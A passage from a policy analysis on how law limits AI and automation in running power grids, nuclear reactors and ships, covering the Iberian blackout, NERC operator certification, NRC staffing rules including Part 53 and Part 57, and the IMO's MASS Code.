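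The most useful human decision may have come the day before the blackout, when Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, scheduled ten conventional power plants to regulate voltage on the 28th. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the number eventually connected was the lowest since the start of the year. The power companies' association, aelēc, argues that the blackout was avoidable and blames Red Eléctrica. A report it commissioned, summarised in Strategic Energy's *The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025), puts Spain's capacity to absorb reactive power that day at 60% of the usual margin. Red Eléctrica (2025) replies that it made the necessary calculations and was entitled to assume that power plants would follow the regulations, which some did not.

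Both sides have an interest in the answer, since aelēc's members own power plants. The panel's findings partly support each side. Several conventional plants did not fully meet their obligations, and the panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. A more cautious planner could have scheduled that reserve.

Automatic load shedding also failed to stop the cascade. It worked as intended, but it was designed for shortages of generation, which lower the frequency, and this cascade was driven by high voltage. The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically instead of waiting for a person to do it. A simple controller could do this without AI, and it would take a task away from certified operators without any change to the law on certification.

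People mattered most during the restoration, because restarting a grid means improvising with whichever plants are available, and it takes long enough for human judgement to make a difference. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission system at about 4 a.m. Attempts to restart several Spanish regions independently failed, and crews had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Phone failures at some power plants and local networks slowed the work.

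Other failures leave operators more time. On 4 July 2025 a broken wire took a 400-kilovolt line out of service in the Czech Republic, and generation then fell unexpectedly. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes overloads that began a couple of minutes after the line was lost and then grew. A skilled operator, or software advising one, has a chance to stop such a failure.

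The rapid failures may become more common, partly because of AI's own demand for power. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and other large computing loads, after some of them had abruptly cut their consumption. *NERC warns AI data centers threaten grid reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports drops of more than 1,000 megawatts within seconds, about the output of a large power station. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) says such events leave "little or no room for real-time responses". The alert set out seven actions for grid companies, which had to respond by 3 August.

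### AI in the control room

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It treated AI as an aid to the system operator, who would remain responsible for decisions. AI models have become much better since then, but grid companies still mostly use them as aids to operators.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes software that gives operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster in critical moments. In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI in its control centre, starting with reading and summarising equipment outage reports. The US Department of Energy has paid for similar work through its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that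 the money goes to tools that help manage the grid, support operators in real time and speed up studies of new connections. For planning, EPRI (2025), the US power industry's research institute, lists one project that automates studies and another that uses AI to help choose which power stations to run.

State Grid, which runs the network in most of China, released a large AI model for the power industry in December 2024, for uses from grid planning to customer service. In September 2025 the Chinese government set a target of at least five specialised large models in deep use across the energy industry by 2027. It named power grids among the sectors, but dispatchers still had to hold a certificate.

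Utilities also have non-legal reasons to be cautious about AI. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that they use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to repair first, but that uneven or unauditable results hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what information an AI system had used or why it had acted. That would make it harder to investigate a blackout, because investigators want to know who did what, second by second. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York state auditors who examined utilities' use of AI saw a risk in "growing dependency".

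CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, adds that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI decisions affect the grid. This matters particularly after a blackout. If software handles all routine operation, operators may know less about their network when they have to restore power.

### Whether an AI may give the orders

PER-003 requires a certified person at each real-time position but does not limit how much of the work software may do. It therefore does not prohibit a transmission company from installing an AI system that decides which lines to switch and tells power stations what to do, while a certified operator sits at the desk and watches. Dispatch software has been sending power stations their targets for years with the same standard in force.

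A footnote in the standard supports the same conclusion. It lets people without a certificate perform any of the position's reliability tasks if a certified operator "stationed at that operating position" directly supervises them and keeps ultimate responsibility. NERC (2010) records that the drafting team at first refused requests for such a provision. Software isn't "personnel", so the footnote, which is about trainees and other staff, doesn't strictly apply to it. But if a regulator treated an AI system like a trainee, the system could still lawfully perform these tasks under the same supervision.

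The harder objection comes from NERC's definitions. When NERC revised its training standard, it asked FERC to approve a definition of "System Operator". The term means an individual at a control centre who operates the system in real time or directs its operation. Someone who only watches a screen and has no practical ability to intervene arguably does neither. NERC also defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command by operating personnel, and power stations have a legal duty to comply with one unless doing so would be unsafe or unlawful. If an AI system issued the command by itself, a power station could argue that it had no duty to comply.

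A company could deal with this by having the operator approve each command before it goes out. The operator might also give the AI system standing permission to act within limits, much as engineers set a relay in advance. Standing permission would be legally weaker for unusual orders in an emergency, when the duty to obey matters most. China's regulation raises the same problem, since it gives the on-duty dispatcher the task of issuing orders.

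Running a control room with no operators at all would need a change to PER-003, or at least an official interpretation of it, because the standard's purpose is to have certified people in control of the grid. A lawyer might argue that if software performs every task, the company has no "positions" left to staff, but a company that gave its auditors an empty list would almost certainly face a challenge. The last revision of PER-003, a minor one, took just over six months to go from the NERC board's vote in May 2018 to FERC's approval.

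Short of that, the law leaves a lot of room for AI. PER-003 sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may approve. An operator who approved 300 commands an hour, or one every 12 seconds, could still comply.

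## Nuclear plants: from fixed crews to designs that need no human action

NERC's grid standard requires certified operators but lets each company decide how many it needs. The US rule for nuclear plants sets the number of operators and specifies where some of them must be.

Reactors face stricter rules because their fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The heat is around 6% of full power in the first moments and about half a percent a day later. In a large reactor, half a percent is some 15 megawatts, which can melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away.

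On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and one of its two reactors shut itself down as it should. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow. About half of the core melted.

### The crew that the 1983 rule requires

Until the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, required one licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator who could be on call. The NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG‑1791* (2024) traces the current minimum crew to a July 1983 rule, which followed several studies of the accident. The required crew numbers are in section 50.54(m) of the federal nuclear regulations.

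| Site, with every reactor running | Senior operators | Operators | Licensed people per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Section 50.54(k) requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor runs. Under 50.54(m), a senior operator must also be in the control room, and a senior operator responsible for the whole plant must be on site while any reactor contains fuel.

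This is the strictest mandate in the power sector because it combines all five kinds. Each operator needs a personal licence, the table sets a staffing minimum, several people must be in particular places, and one of them is responsible for the plant. The NRC's design criteria add a manual-control rule by requiring a control room from which people can run the reactor and keep it safe after an accident.

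A large plant's crew costs very little compared with what the plant produces. The NRC's review criteria for such plants call for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations, so a single reactor needs at least 20 people. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $4 million, or about 50 cents per megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time.

A 5-megawatt reactor with the same crew would spend about $100 per megawatt-hour on staffing, more than the usual wholesale price of electricity. This is why the companies most eager to change the rule are those that build small reactors.

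### What only Congress can change

The NRC's rule is based on Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which directs the agency to set "uniform conditions" for licensing individuals as operators of each class of facility, decide what qualifications they need and issue their licences. The NRC can't repeal that section, however safe a new design is.

But the Act requires much less than the 1983 rule. It defines an operator as any individual who manipulates the controls of a facility, but it sets no minimum number of operators and doesn't require them to be at the plant. The NRC added both requirements itself and can remove them through ordinary rulemaking. On a literal reading of the Act, a reactor whose controls no individual ever manipulates might not need an operator, though the NRC has not adopted that reading.

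### Twelve reactors in one control room

The 1983 rule was a problem for NuScale Power, an American company that designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, or modules, in one building. Each module produces 50 megawatts of electricity. The modules sit in a shared pool that absorbs their heat in an emergency, and water circulates through each reactor without pumps. The plant doesn't need emergency diesel generators for safety.

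The NRC (2023) explains in its rule certifying the design that the 1983 table does not cover running more than two reactors from one control room. A separate paragraph requires a licensed person at the controls for each fueled reactor. A full NuScale plant would have needed 12 people at the controls, while producing less power than many single reactors do with a crew of four.

| Plant and crew | Licensed people per shift | Megawatts per person |
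|---|---|---|
| Large reactor of 1,000 MW under the 1983 rule | 4 | 250 |
| NuScale, with one person at the controls per module | 12 | 50 |
| NuScale's 2015 proposal | 6 | 100 |
| NuScale's later plan, approved in 2021 | 3 | 200 |

In 2015 NuScale proposed that six people run all 12 modules. It tested a crew of three operators and three senior operators under difficult conditions, and the NRC accepted the result. The agency then included the smaller crew in its design certification, which took effect in February 2023, so that a plant using the design would not need an exemption from the 1983 table.

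By then NuScale Power had already asked for a smaller crew. The *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), which includes the NRC's evaluation, proposes staffing the whole plant with one operator and two senior operators, and eliminating the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew diagnose an accident.

The NRC had introduced the advisor post after Three Mile Island. By January 1980, every plant had to have an advisor on duty who had an engineering degree or the equivalent and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The agency meant the dedicated advisor to be temporary while it improved operators' training and emergency procedures. In 1985 it let plants combine the job with that of a senior operator. NRC staff still saw a need for the advisor in 1993, after many of the improvements had been made, and NuScale won approval to drop the post only in 2021.

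To support the crew of three, NuScale built a simulator of a 12-module control room and tested crews on accidents the plant's designers had planned for, more severe accidents that went beyond the design, and events that affected several modules at once. NuScale measured how well the crews did their tasks, how heavy their workload was and whether they understood what was happening. NRC staff audited the work in August 2020, sent 15 questions that October and approved the plan in May 2021.

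The tests are good evidence about overload, the obvious danger when three people look after 12 reactors. They are weaker evidence about long quiet periods, because people who know they are being tested are probably more alert than a crew that has gone months without an incident. NuScale also ran the tests itself, although the NRC examined its methods and scenarios. There is no better evidence from real operation yet, because NuScale and a group of utilities cancelled the first planned American plant in November 2023.

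NuScale greatly reduced the staffing minimum, but three people are still required, and the rules on where operators must be are largely unchanged. Someone must be at the controls, a senior operator must be in the control room, and a senior operator responsible for the whole plant must be on site. An owner who uses the certified design and wants three people instead of six must also request an exemption from the staffing table in the 2023 certification.

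### Part 53 and the plant that needs no help

Part 53 is a set of licensing rules that the NRC published on 30 March 2026 as an alternative to its older ones. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Congress had ordered the NRC to write rules for any reactor technology because the older ones assumed large reactors cooled by ordinary water.

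Part 53 has no fixed staffing table. If a plant relies on its operators to deal with accidents, the applicant proposes a crew and supports it with an analysis of the work. In its 2024 draft guidance, the NRC tells reviewers to check how many reactors each operator would handle and how quickly the crew could reach someone with engineering expertise. The NRC also anticipates that an applicant might want to control several sites from one room or let staff monitor a plant from portable devices.

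A plant can avoid most of these requirements if it qualifies as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". Section 53.800, reproduced in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, requires a design to meet all five of its criteria. The examples of failure in the table are only illustrations.

| Subject | What the applicant must show | Example of a design that would fail |
|---|---|---|
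| Safety limits | The plant meets the required safety limits in an accident without counting on anyone to act | Staff must start a backup pump to keep radiation doses low |
| Risk assessment | The calculated results of possible accidents are acceptable with no human help | The risk is acceptable only if the crew usually notices a leak |
| Division of tasks | No function needed for safety depends on a human action | An operator has the job of isolating a broken pipe |
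| Errors and breakdowns | Staff can't credibly disable the safety features by mistake, and needn't take over when equipment fails | An operator can switch off the emergency cooling |
| Defence in depth | The plant's layers of protection don't depend on important human actions | The last layer is a crew with a portable pump |

The fourth criterion rules out an accident like Three Mile Island, where the automatic system worked until people interfered. In response to that accident, the 1983 rule required more qualified people in the control room. Part 53 allows a designer to address the risk by making sure that nobody in the control room can cause such a failure.

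Small reactors cool more easily without human action because they produce less heat after shutdown and have more surface area per unit of volume. In 2023, engineers at Shidao Bay in China cut the power to two gas-cooled reactor modules while they were running. Both shut down and cooled naturally, without emergency cooling systems or any action by the staff.

The criteria would be much harder to meet with an AI system that replaced the operators of an existing large reactor. The plant's safety analysis depends on people taking certain actions, and the owner would have to show that the software could take them, even with broken equipment and misleading instruments. Section 53.800 allows engineered protections as well as natural ones, so software isn't excluded, but a designer who can rely on heat flowing through a steel wall has far less to prove. Repealing the 1983 table would therefore not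 be enough to let AI run today's reactors alone.

A self-reliant plant can also lack operational autonomy. The five criteria concern whether it stays safe with no human action. A reactor that shuts down at the first sign of trouble and waits for a repair crew could meet all five, but a data centre next door would lose its power. To support Cotra's self-sufficient AI, the reactor would also have to diagnose the fault, repair itself, restart and eventually obtain new fuel, none of which section 53.800 requires.

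### A licence without an application

Part 53 still requires licensed people at a self-reliant plant, but it makes the licence much easier to get. An ordinary reactor operator applies to the NRC, passes medical checks, a written exam and a practical test, and receives a personal licence. A "generally licensed reactor operator" instead holds a general licence, which under the NRC's *Part 53* takes effect without an application or licensing documents for a particular person.

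A general licence covers everyone who meets the conditions set in a regulation. The NRC has long used general licences for low-risk radioactive products, such as some exit signs, so their owners don't have to apply for one. At a self-reliant plant, the owner trains and examines the operators, and those who meet the conditions are licensed automatically.

Two phrases in the Atomic Energy Act help explain how this could satisfy section 107. The NRC must issue licences "in such form as the Commission may prescribe", which leaves room for a licence without a personal document. The Act's uniform conditions apply separately to each class of facility, and section 53.800 describes self-reliant plants as a class with similar operating and technical characteristics.

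An opponent could reply that Congress told the NRC to license individuals, and that an agency that never examines them isn't licensing them. That argument has some force, particularly since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The NRC can answer that it still sets the conditions and that the owner must follow them.

The general licence still requires a credential, though a light one. Under the version of Part 53 described in the NRC's 2024 guidance, only licensed operators, including generally licensed ones, may manipulate the controls. In an emergency, the owner may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public, but a licensed person must first approve the departure. An AI system could recommend the departure but could not authorise it.

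The NRC says Part 53 also removes an "onsite" limitation, so that staff can perform some operation and maintenance duties from remote facilities. With suitable safeguards, a plant may change its output automatically in response to an outside signal, such as a new target from grid dispatch software.

### Microreactors and one operator for a fleet

Microreactors produce between a few kilowatts and tens of megawatts. Manufacturers hope to build them in factories and deliver some in containers to mines, military bases, remote towns and data centres. Reactors this small would be uneconomic if every site needed its own crew.

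On 1 May 2026 the NRC published a proposal for a separate set of rules, Part 57. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) estimates that the rules would save the industry and the agency $3.76 billion or $11.84 billion, depending on how heavily the calculation discounts future savings. The NRC thinks it could license a plant within 6 to 12 months of accepting the application if everything goes well.

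Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that a reactor would qualify if its accident consequences and fuel mass each stayed under a set limit. Reviewers could then focus on the worst accident imaginable instead of working through a long list of possible ones. If even that accident does little harm outside the plant, a quick human response matters much less.

The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation among the features an applicant could include. Staffing and qualification requirements would reflect operators' smaller role. If no operator action is critical to safety, the applicant could propose its own programme for ensuring staff are fit for duty, which at other plants includes drug and alcohol testing. The NRC would send inspectors for particular checks instead of keeping one at each plant full time.

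According to Power Magazine, Part 57 could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet. A company with 20 reactors of 5 megawatts each might run them from one remote post that five people staff in rotation. At $200,000 a person per year, the licensed staff would cost about $1.30 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $100 if each reactor needed the crew that the 1983 table requires. Removing the last operator would save only $1.30 more, so once one person can watch 20 reactors, the requirement for a licensed operator by itself hardly affects whether the business makes money.

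When 20 reactors share one operator, a storm, software fault or cyberattack could affect them all in the same minute, leaving that person little time for each. Either the design has to keep every reactor safe without the operator's help, or the company has to show that the operator can cope, as NuScale did with its multi-module tests. The proposal also requires a cybersecurity programme based on the harm an attack could cause.

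Some microreactors would still need the old kind of licensing. The Part 57 section headings that the NRC corrected in May 2026 cover generally licensed operators. They also cover operators and senior operators at "operator-dependent facilities", who would apply for licences and meet medical requirements. Part 57 thus keeps Part 53's distinction between plants that rely on people for safety and those that don't.

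The NRC doesn't appear to have finalized Part 57 by early December 2026, although its deadline was 23 November. In a separate rule it approved that October, the NRC still wrote that Part 57 would apply "if finalized".

The law requires guards as well as operators. Security rules for large plants have long required at least ten armed responders on site at all times, more than twice the licensed crew of a single reactor. A microreactor company that moved its operators to a distant control room would save little if it still had to station guards at every reactor. Part 53 offers a performance-based alternative for security, but the company would need to qualify under that too.

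### The executive order and its critics

The deadline came from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had nine months to propose a revision of all its regulations and 18 months to finish it. The order also requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to create a process for licensing microreactors in large numbers.

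Some of these reforms began before the order. Congress asked for Part 53 in a 2019 law, and in 2024 it told the NRC to develop an approach for microreactors by July 2027. The order moved that deadline up by about eight months, but the NRC published its proposal for Part 57 more than two months late.

Existing plants may also get some relief. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the main changes in a package the NRC proposed in September. One would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but none of the listed changes would alter crew size.

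Another part of the order deals with reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. These departments can approve demonstration reactors outside the NRC's commercial licensing system. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes an October 2026 rule that lets companies use the resulting analyses and test data when they apply for a commercial licence. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) reports that guidance for applicants took effect on 23 November.

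A demonstration reactor's accident record can't show that the reactor is safe enough. One of the NRC's benchmarks is a chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. By the same calculation as for autonomous ships, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without such damage. The world's commercial reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and several of their cores have melted. Engineers can still use a demonstration to test the physics, for instance by deliberately cutting off the cooling, as they did at Shidao Bay.

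The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies and often criticises the AI industry, attacked the broader programme in *Fission for Algorithms*, published in November 2025. It argued that officials were using the idea of an AI race to justify weaker nuclear regulation, and that political pressure and fixed deadlines threatened the NRC's independence. Some of the NRC's later plans support that worry. Its list of rules as of March 2026 includes one to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews reactor designs.

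The NRC has responded publicly to such concerns by saying that faster decisions don't mean lower standards. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the September package "maintains strong safety margins". The agency received 136 comments on its plan to use evidence from the two departments. In response, it clarified in the final rule that applicants must still meet every applicable requirement. They must also identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

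That reply addresses what the rules require, but AI Now's objection is largely about who applies them and under what pressure. The objection matters more for the new rules than for the 1983 rule, because an inspector can check a fixed crew by counting the people in the room. Reviewers deciding whether a plant meets the five criteria in section 53.800 have to judge a long analysis of rare accidents, and a mistake may stay hidden for decades. If the NRC loses experienced staff or has too little time, a performance-based rule becomes less reliable.

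### Canada, the United Kingdom and China

Canada's regulations require enough qualified workers to do the work safely. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission certifies people in key control-room jobs, and each plant has a minimum staff complement under its licence. The commission can therefore agree to a different crew for a new design without rewriting a national staffing table.

In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches conditions to each site's licence. The company itself appoints the "duly authorised persons" who control and supervise important operations, much as European grid companies certify their own staff. The UK sets no national minimum crew, but suitably qualified people must control and supervise any operation that may affect safety, so a plant with no supervisor would need a change to its licence. The regulator can change these conditions itself, whereas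 the NRC must follow section 107 unless Congress changes it.

China's rules on credentials are closer to the American ones. Under regulations from 1986, only someone with a state operator's licence may work a reactor's controls, and only a senior operator may direct others to do so. Operators at Shidao Bay need these licences too, even though the reactors there have been shown to cool down without operator action.

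## Ships: the master, the crew and the lookout

Governments have agreed the basic rules on ships' crews by treaty because one ship can involve many countries. A cargo ship may belong to a Greek company, fly the Liberian flag, employ a Filipino crew and call at ports in six countries, whereas a nuclear plant and its operators come under one national regulator. Each flag state applies the rules to its own ships, and other countries can check that ships calling at their ports comply.

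### What the four treaties require

| Treaty | What it requires | Must a human do it? | Must the human be on board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention (1982), article 94 | A qualified master and officers in charge of each ship, and a suitable crew | Yes | Not expressly |
| SOLAS (1974), on ship safety | Enough crew for safety, and a document stating the minimum | Yes | Not expressly, though the drafters assumed it |
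| STCW (1978), on training and watchkeeping | Certificates for officers, and an officer on the bridge at all times | Yes | Yes |
| Collision regulations (1972), rule 5 | A proper lookout "by sight and hearing" | Disputed | Disputed |

Article 94 in the *Extract from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea* requires each country to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. It also requires every ship to be "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications. Charts and navigational equipment must be "on board", but the passage about the master doesn't include those words. The omission is probably an accident, because hardly anyone in 1982 imagined a master being anywhere else, but a government that wants to allow a master ashore can still rely on it.

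SOLAS requires governments to keep their ships "sufficiently and efficiently manned" (Nippon Foundation, *Ships' manning*), but it sets no number, so each government decides how many people are sufficient. The chapter containing this rule covers nearly all ships on all voyages, according to the British government's *SOLAS V on Safety of Navigation*, so it applies even to a ferry that never leaves one fjord. SOLAS also requires that, in fog or heavy traffic, the crew be able to take over from the autopilot immediately and a qualified helmsman be available without delay.

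The STCW convention contains the clearest presence rule, which requires the officer on watch to be "physically present on the navigating bridge or in a directly associated location", such as the chartroom. At night a second person normally keeps the lookout, although the IMO once let flag states run trials without that person. According to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1984), the treaty applies to seafarers "serving on board sea-going ships". It therefore doesn't regulate someone who steers a ship from an office, but it also doesn't allow that person to replace the officer on the bridge.

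The lookout rule is harder to interpret. It places the duty on "every vessel", not on a person, and calls for "all available means" as well as sight and hearing. On one reading, cameras and microphones satisfy the rule if they provide enough information to assess the risk of collision fully, since that is its stated purpose. On another, a person must keep the lookout, because sight and hearing are human senses and other parts of the regulations rely on the judgement of an experienced seafarer. A remote operator watching a live video feed fits the wording better than software that classifies images without showing them to anyone. No international court has settled the question.

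### A safe manning document with 13 names to fill

The flag state issues each ship a minimum safe manning document, which sets the minimum number of crew. The IMO's *Resolution A.1047(27)* gives governments principles for setting that number but no formula. In Luxembourg, the owner proposes the numbers and ranks to the maritime administration, according to CAM's *Minimum Safe Manning Document*. The United Kingdom requires a document for every British seagoing ship of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume, not weight) or more, according to *Merchant Shipping Notice 1868 Amendment 1*.

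A safe manning document is short. A British schedule from 1992, *Contents of Safe Manning Document*, requires it to include the ship's identity, a table of crew numbers and grades, and a statement that the ship is safely manned if it never goes to sea with fewer crew than the table lists. The table below is an invented but realistic example for a bulk carrier of 30,000 gross tonnage.

| Post | Number | Main reason |
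|---|---|---|
| Master | 1 | Commands the ship and usually keeps no regular watch |
| Chief mate and two other deck officers | 3 | One of them is always on the bridge |
| Deck ratings | 3 | Night lookout, mooring and upkeep |
| Chief engineer | 1 | Runs the engine department |
| Other engineers | 2 | Repairs, and turns on call at night |
| Engine ratings | 2 | Upkeep of machinery |
| Cook | 1 | Feeds the crew |
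| **Total** | **13** | |

The rules on hours of rest explain much of this. STCW requires at least 77 hours of rest a week for each watchkeeper, which leaves at most 91 for work. Three deck officers sharing the bridge each stand watch for 56 hours a week. Two would each stand 84 hours, which is legal but leaves only seven hours a week for paperwork, cargo and drills. Some small coastal ships sail this way, with the master and one mate alternating every six hours.

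The ship carries a cook because it carries 12 other crew members. International labour rules generally require a qualified cook once the prescribed crew reaches ten. This duty is presence-triggered, as are many of the rules on cabins and lifeboats, so an owner who removes the whole crew also saves the cost of looking after them.

Many ships of this size sail with 20 people or more, because the owner wants extra crew for maintenance. On such a ship, lowering the legal minimum from 13 to 11 would not change the crew size. The minimum limits automation only when the owner could run the ship with fewer than 13.

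### Engine rooms that nobody watches at night

Engine rooms once needed a watch around the clock. On many modern cargo ships, the engineers work during the day, make a last round in the evening and leave the machinery to run by itself until morning. Sensors check for fire, flooding, high temperatures and low oil pressure. If a pump fails, a standby pump starts automatically. An alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin, and if the engineer doesn't respond within a few minutes, the system alerts other people.

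SOLAS has allowed unattended machinery spaces for decades, under a performance-based rule. The arrangements must make the ship as safe as one with people in those spaces, and the flag state must be satisfied that they do. STCW also allows the engineer in charge of the watch to be "immediately available and on call" instead of standing beside the engine. Without approval for unattended running, the invented bulk carrier might need another engineer and another rating, bringing its crew to 15.

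The automation therefore removed a watch and perhaps two jobs, but left five people in the engine department who can repair things or help in an emergency. The engineer on call is a few decks away, and having the nearest engineer on another continent would be a much bigger step. Even the present arrangement has a weakness, since one failure can set off dozens of alarms. The IMO plans new performance standards for alarms in engine control rooms by 2028, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by DNV, a company that certifies ships.

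A South Korean project would extend the same idea to the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *ABS, Polaris Shipping, HHI & AVIKUS Sign Agreement for Unmanned Bridge* reports that four companies agreed in 2026 to study a "conditional unmanned bridge", which would be left empty only under certain conditions. If the engine stops in the open ocean, the ship can usually drift while somebody wakes up and goes below, but the crew may have much less time to avoid a fishing boat across the bow. The conditions would therefore have to exclude busy waters or require a very early warning.

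### What the MASS Code allows

The MASS Code (for "maritime autonomous surface ships") took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so most of its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall". The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes it as covering cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. It does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft. The IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable.

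A ship with a full crew aboard can still come under the code if software or a remote operator has taken over one of the crew's functions, such as avoiding collisions. The code then applies to that function. More automation alone doesn't bring a ship under the code, so an ordinary autopilot doesn't make a ship autonomous.

In the preamble to its code for autonomous ships, the IMO acknowledges that its older treaties assume a minimum crew on board. The code can't repeal those treaties because it is voluntary, so it supplements them. If an autonomous ship meets a SOLAS requirement in a different way, the flag state records the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's certificates.

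To satisfy STCW's bridge rule, the code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as a location "directly associated" with the bridge. According to the IMO, one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of such centres to decide this and wanted to wait for evidence from operation, but the working group kept the provision. The provision strains STCW's wording, because the drafters gave a chartroom as an example of such a location. The code is voluntary, so other governments are free to reject this interpretation.

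The human master, who may be ashore, is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene. The rule the unions wanted, that the master should be aboard if anyone else is, gives owners a reason to remove the last person, because keeping even one mechanic aboard means keeping a master there too. The provision refers to "crew or persons on board", which literally includes people rescued from the sea. The drafters can't have meant to include them, because another chapter requires a way for rescued people to talk to the remote centre.

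That chapter also addresses part of Christian Spain's objection that ships without crews can't help people in distress. The ship needs a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew and somewhere safe for survivors to stay, but it still has no sailor who can be lowered over the side to reach someone unconscious.

Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those STCW requires for the same work at sea, plus training in remote operation and on the particular ship. The flag state may count experience at a remote centre as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. Masters could eventually spend most of their careers ashore as a result, although they would first need the sea time to earn the certificate. The IMO plans to write detailed guidance on training during the trial period, and binding standards later.

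### One master for several ships

The code lets several masters take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible for a ship at any moment. It doesn't limit how many ships one master may be responsible for, a question the IMO postponed in 2025.

Other provisions show that the drafters expected people to handle more than one ship. If a screen shows alerts from several ships, the operator must be able to sort them by ship and pass some ships to another desk. Each ship keeps its own safe manning document, even when one centre controls many. The centre also needs a master plan for its watches, approved by every flag state involved. A flag state that approved a centre for one ship may need to review its assumptions when the owner adds a second.

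The savings from remote operation come mainly from having one operator watch several ships. On the invented bulk carrier, three officers keep the bridge watch, and if the company has about as many at home on leave, it employs six. Staffing a remote post around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Moving the watch ashore for one ship therefore saves fewer than two jobs, before counting the cost of the centre. If one operator can watch three ships, the post needs only 1.4 people per ship.

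When an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A master with five ships could hardly be dedicated to two of them at once, so a cautious flag state might require a reserve of masters or refuse to let one master command several ships.

### Can a ship be fully autonomous?

The code allows software to do nearly all the work, including autonomously planning a voyage, watching the surroundings, avoiding collisions and following the route. An "agent", which the code defines as a human or software, may also supervise a function, so one program can check another.

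The master must still approve the voyage plan and any change to it before the navigation system uses it. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The code also states that operating a ship "without any human interaction has limitations", and that the people responsible must always be able and prepared to take over. This rules out operational autonomy, because a human must stand by for faults and emergencies.

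A ship under the code must still be able to stay safe on its own for a while. If it can no longer operate within its approved limits, for example because the satellite link has failed in bad weather, it should enter a "fallback state" that the designer has defined in advance. This might mean slowing down, holding position or anchoring. The fallback must avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment, but the code doesn't say how long the ship must be able to remain in it. Like a reactor that has shut itself down and produces no power, a ship anchored to wait for a technician may be safe but isn't delivering its cargo.

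The legal scholar Friedman (2026), working from a draft of the code, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the code's own definition of an autonomous ship. Friedman also wonders whether the manning rules would keep people on board, and whether systems ashore and afloat could communicate with no human at either end. In the adopted text, the manning document can assign a post to a remote operator, who is "a qualified person". The ship can therefore sail with no one aboard, but if it depends on remote operators, their centre must be staffed. The contradiction matters less than it seems, because the code applies the word "autonomous" to particular processes and equipment under specified conditions, so a collision-avoidance system can act without human intervention on a ship that has a human master.

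### From a voluntary code to a binding one

The IMO plans to start drafting the binding code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Governments will first gather evidence from ships that use the voluntary code. The committee ran out of time in May to discuss the framework for that work, so it was put on the agenda for December 2026. DNV notes that governments can adopt the binding code even if the evidence-gathering is incomplete, and gives 2032 as the earliest date for it to enter into force.

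The 18 months between an amendment's adoption and its entry into force leave time for governments to object. SOLAS amendments take effect without a vote in each national parliament. Governments count as having accepted an amendment by a date the committee sets, unless more than a third of them object or the objectors together register at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of that tonnage. With a few allies, they could block a provision such as a strict limit on the number of ships per master.

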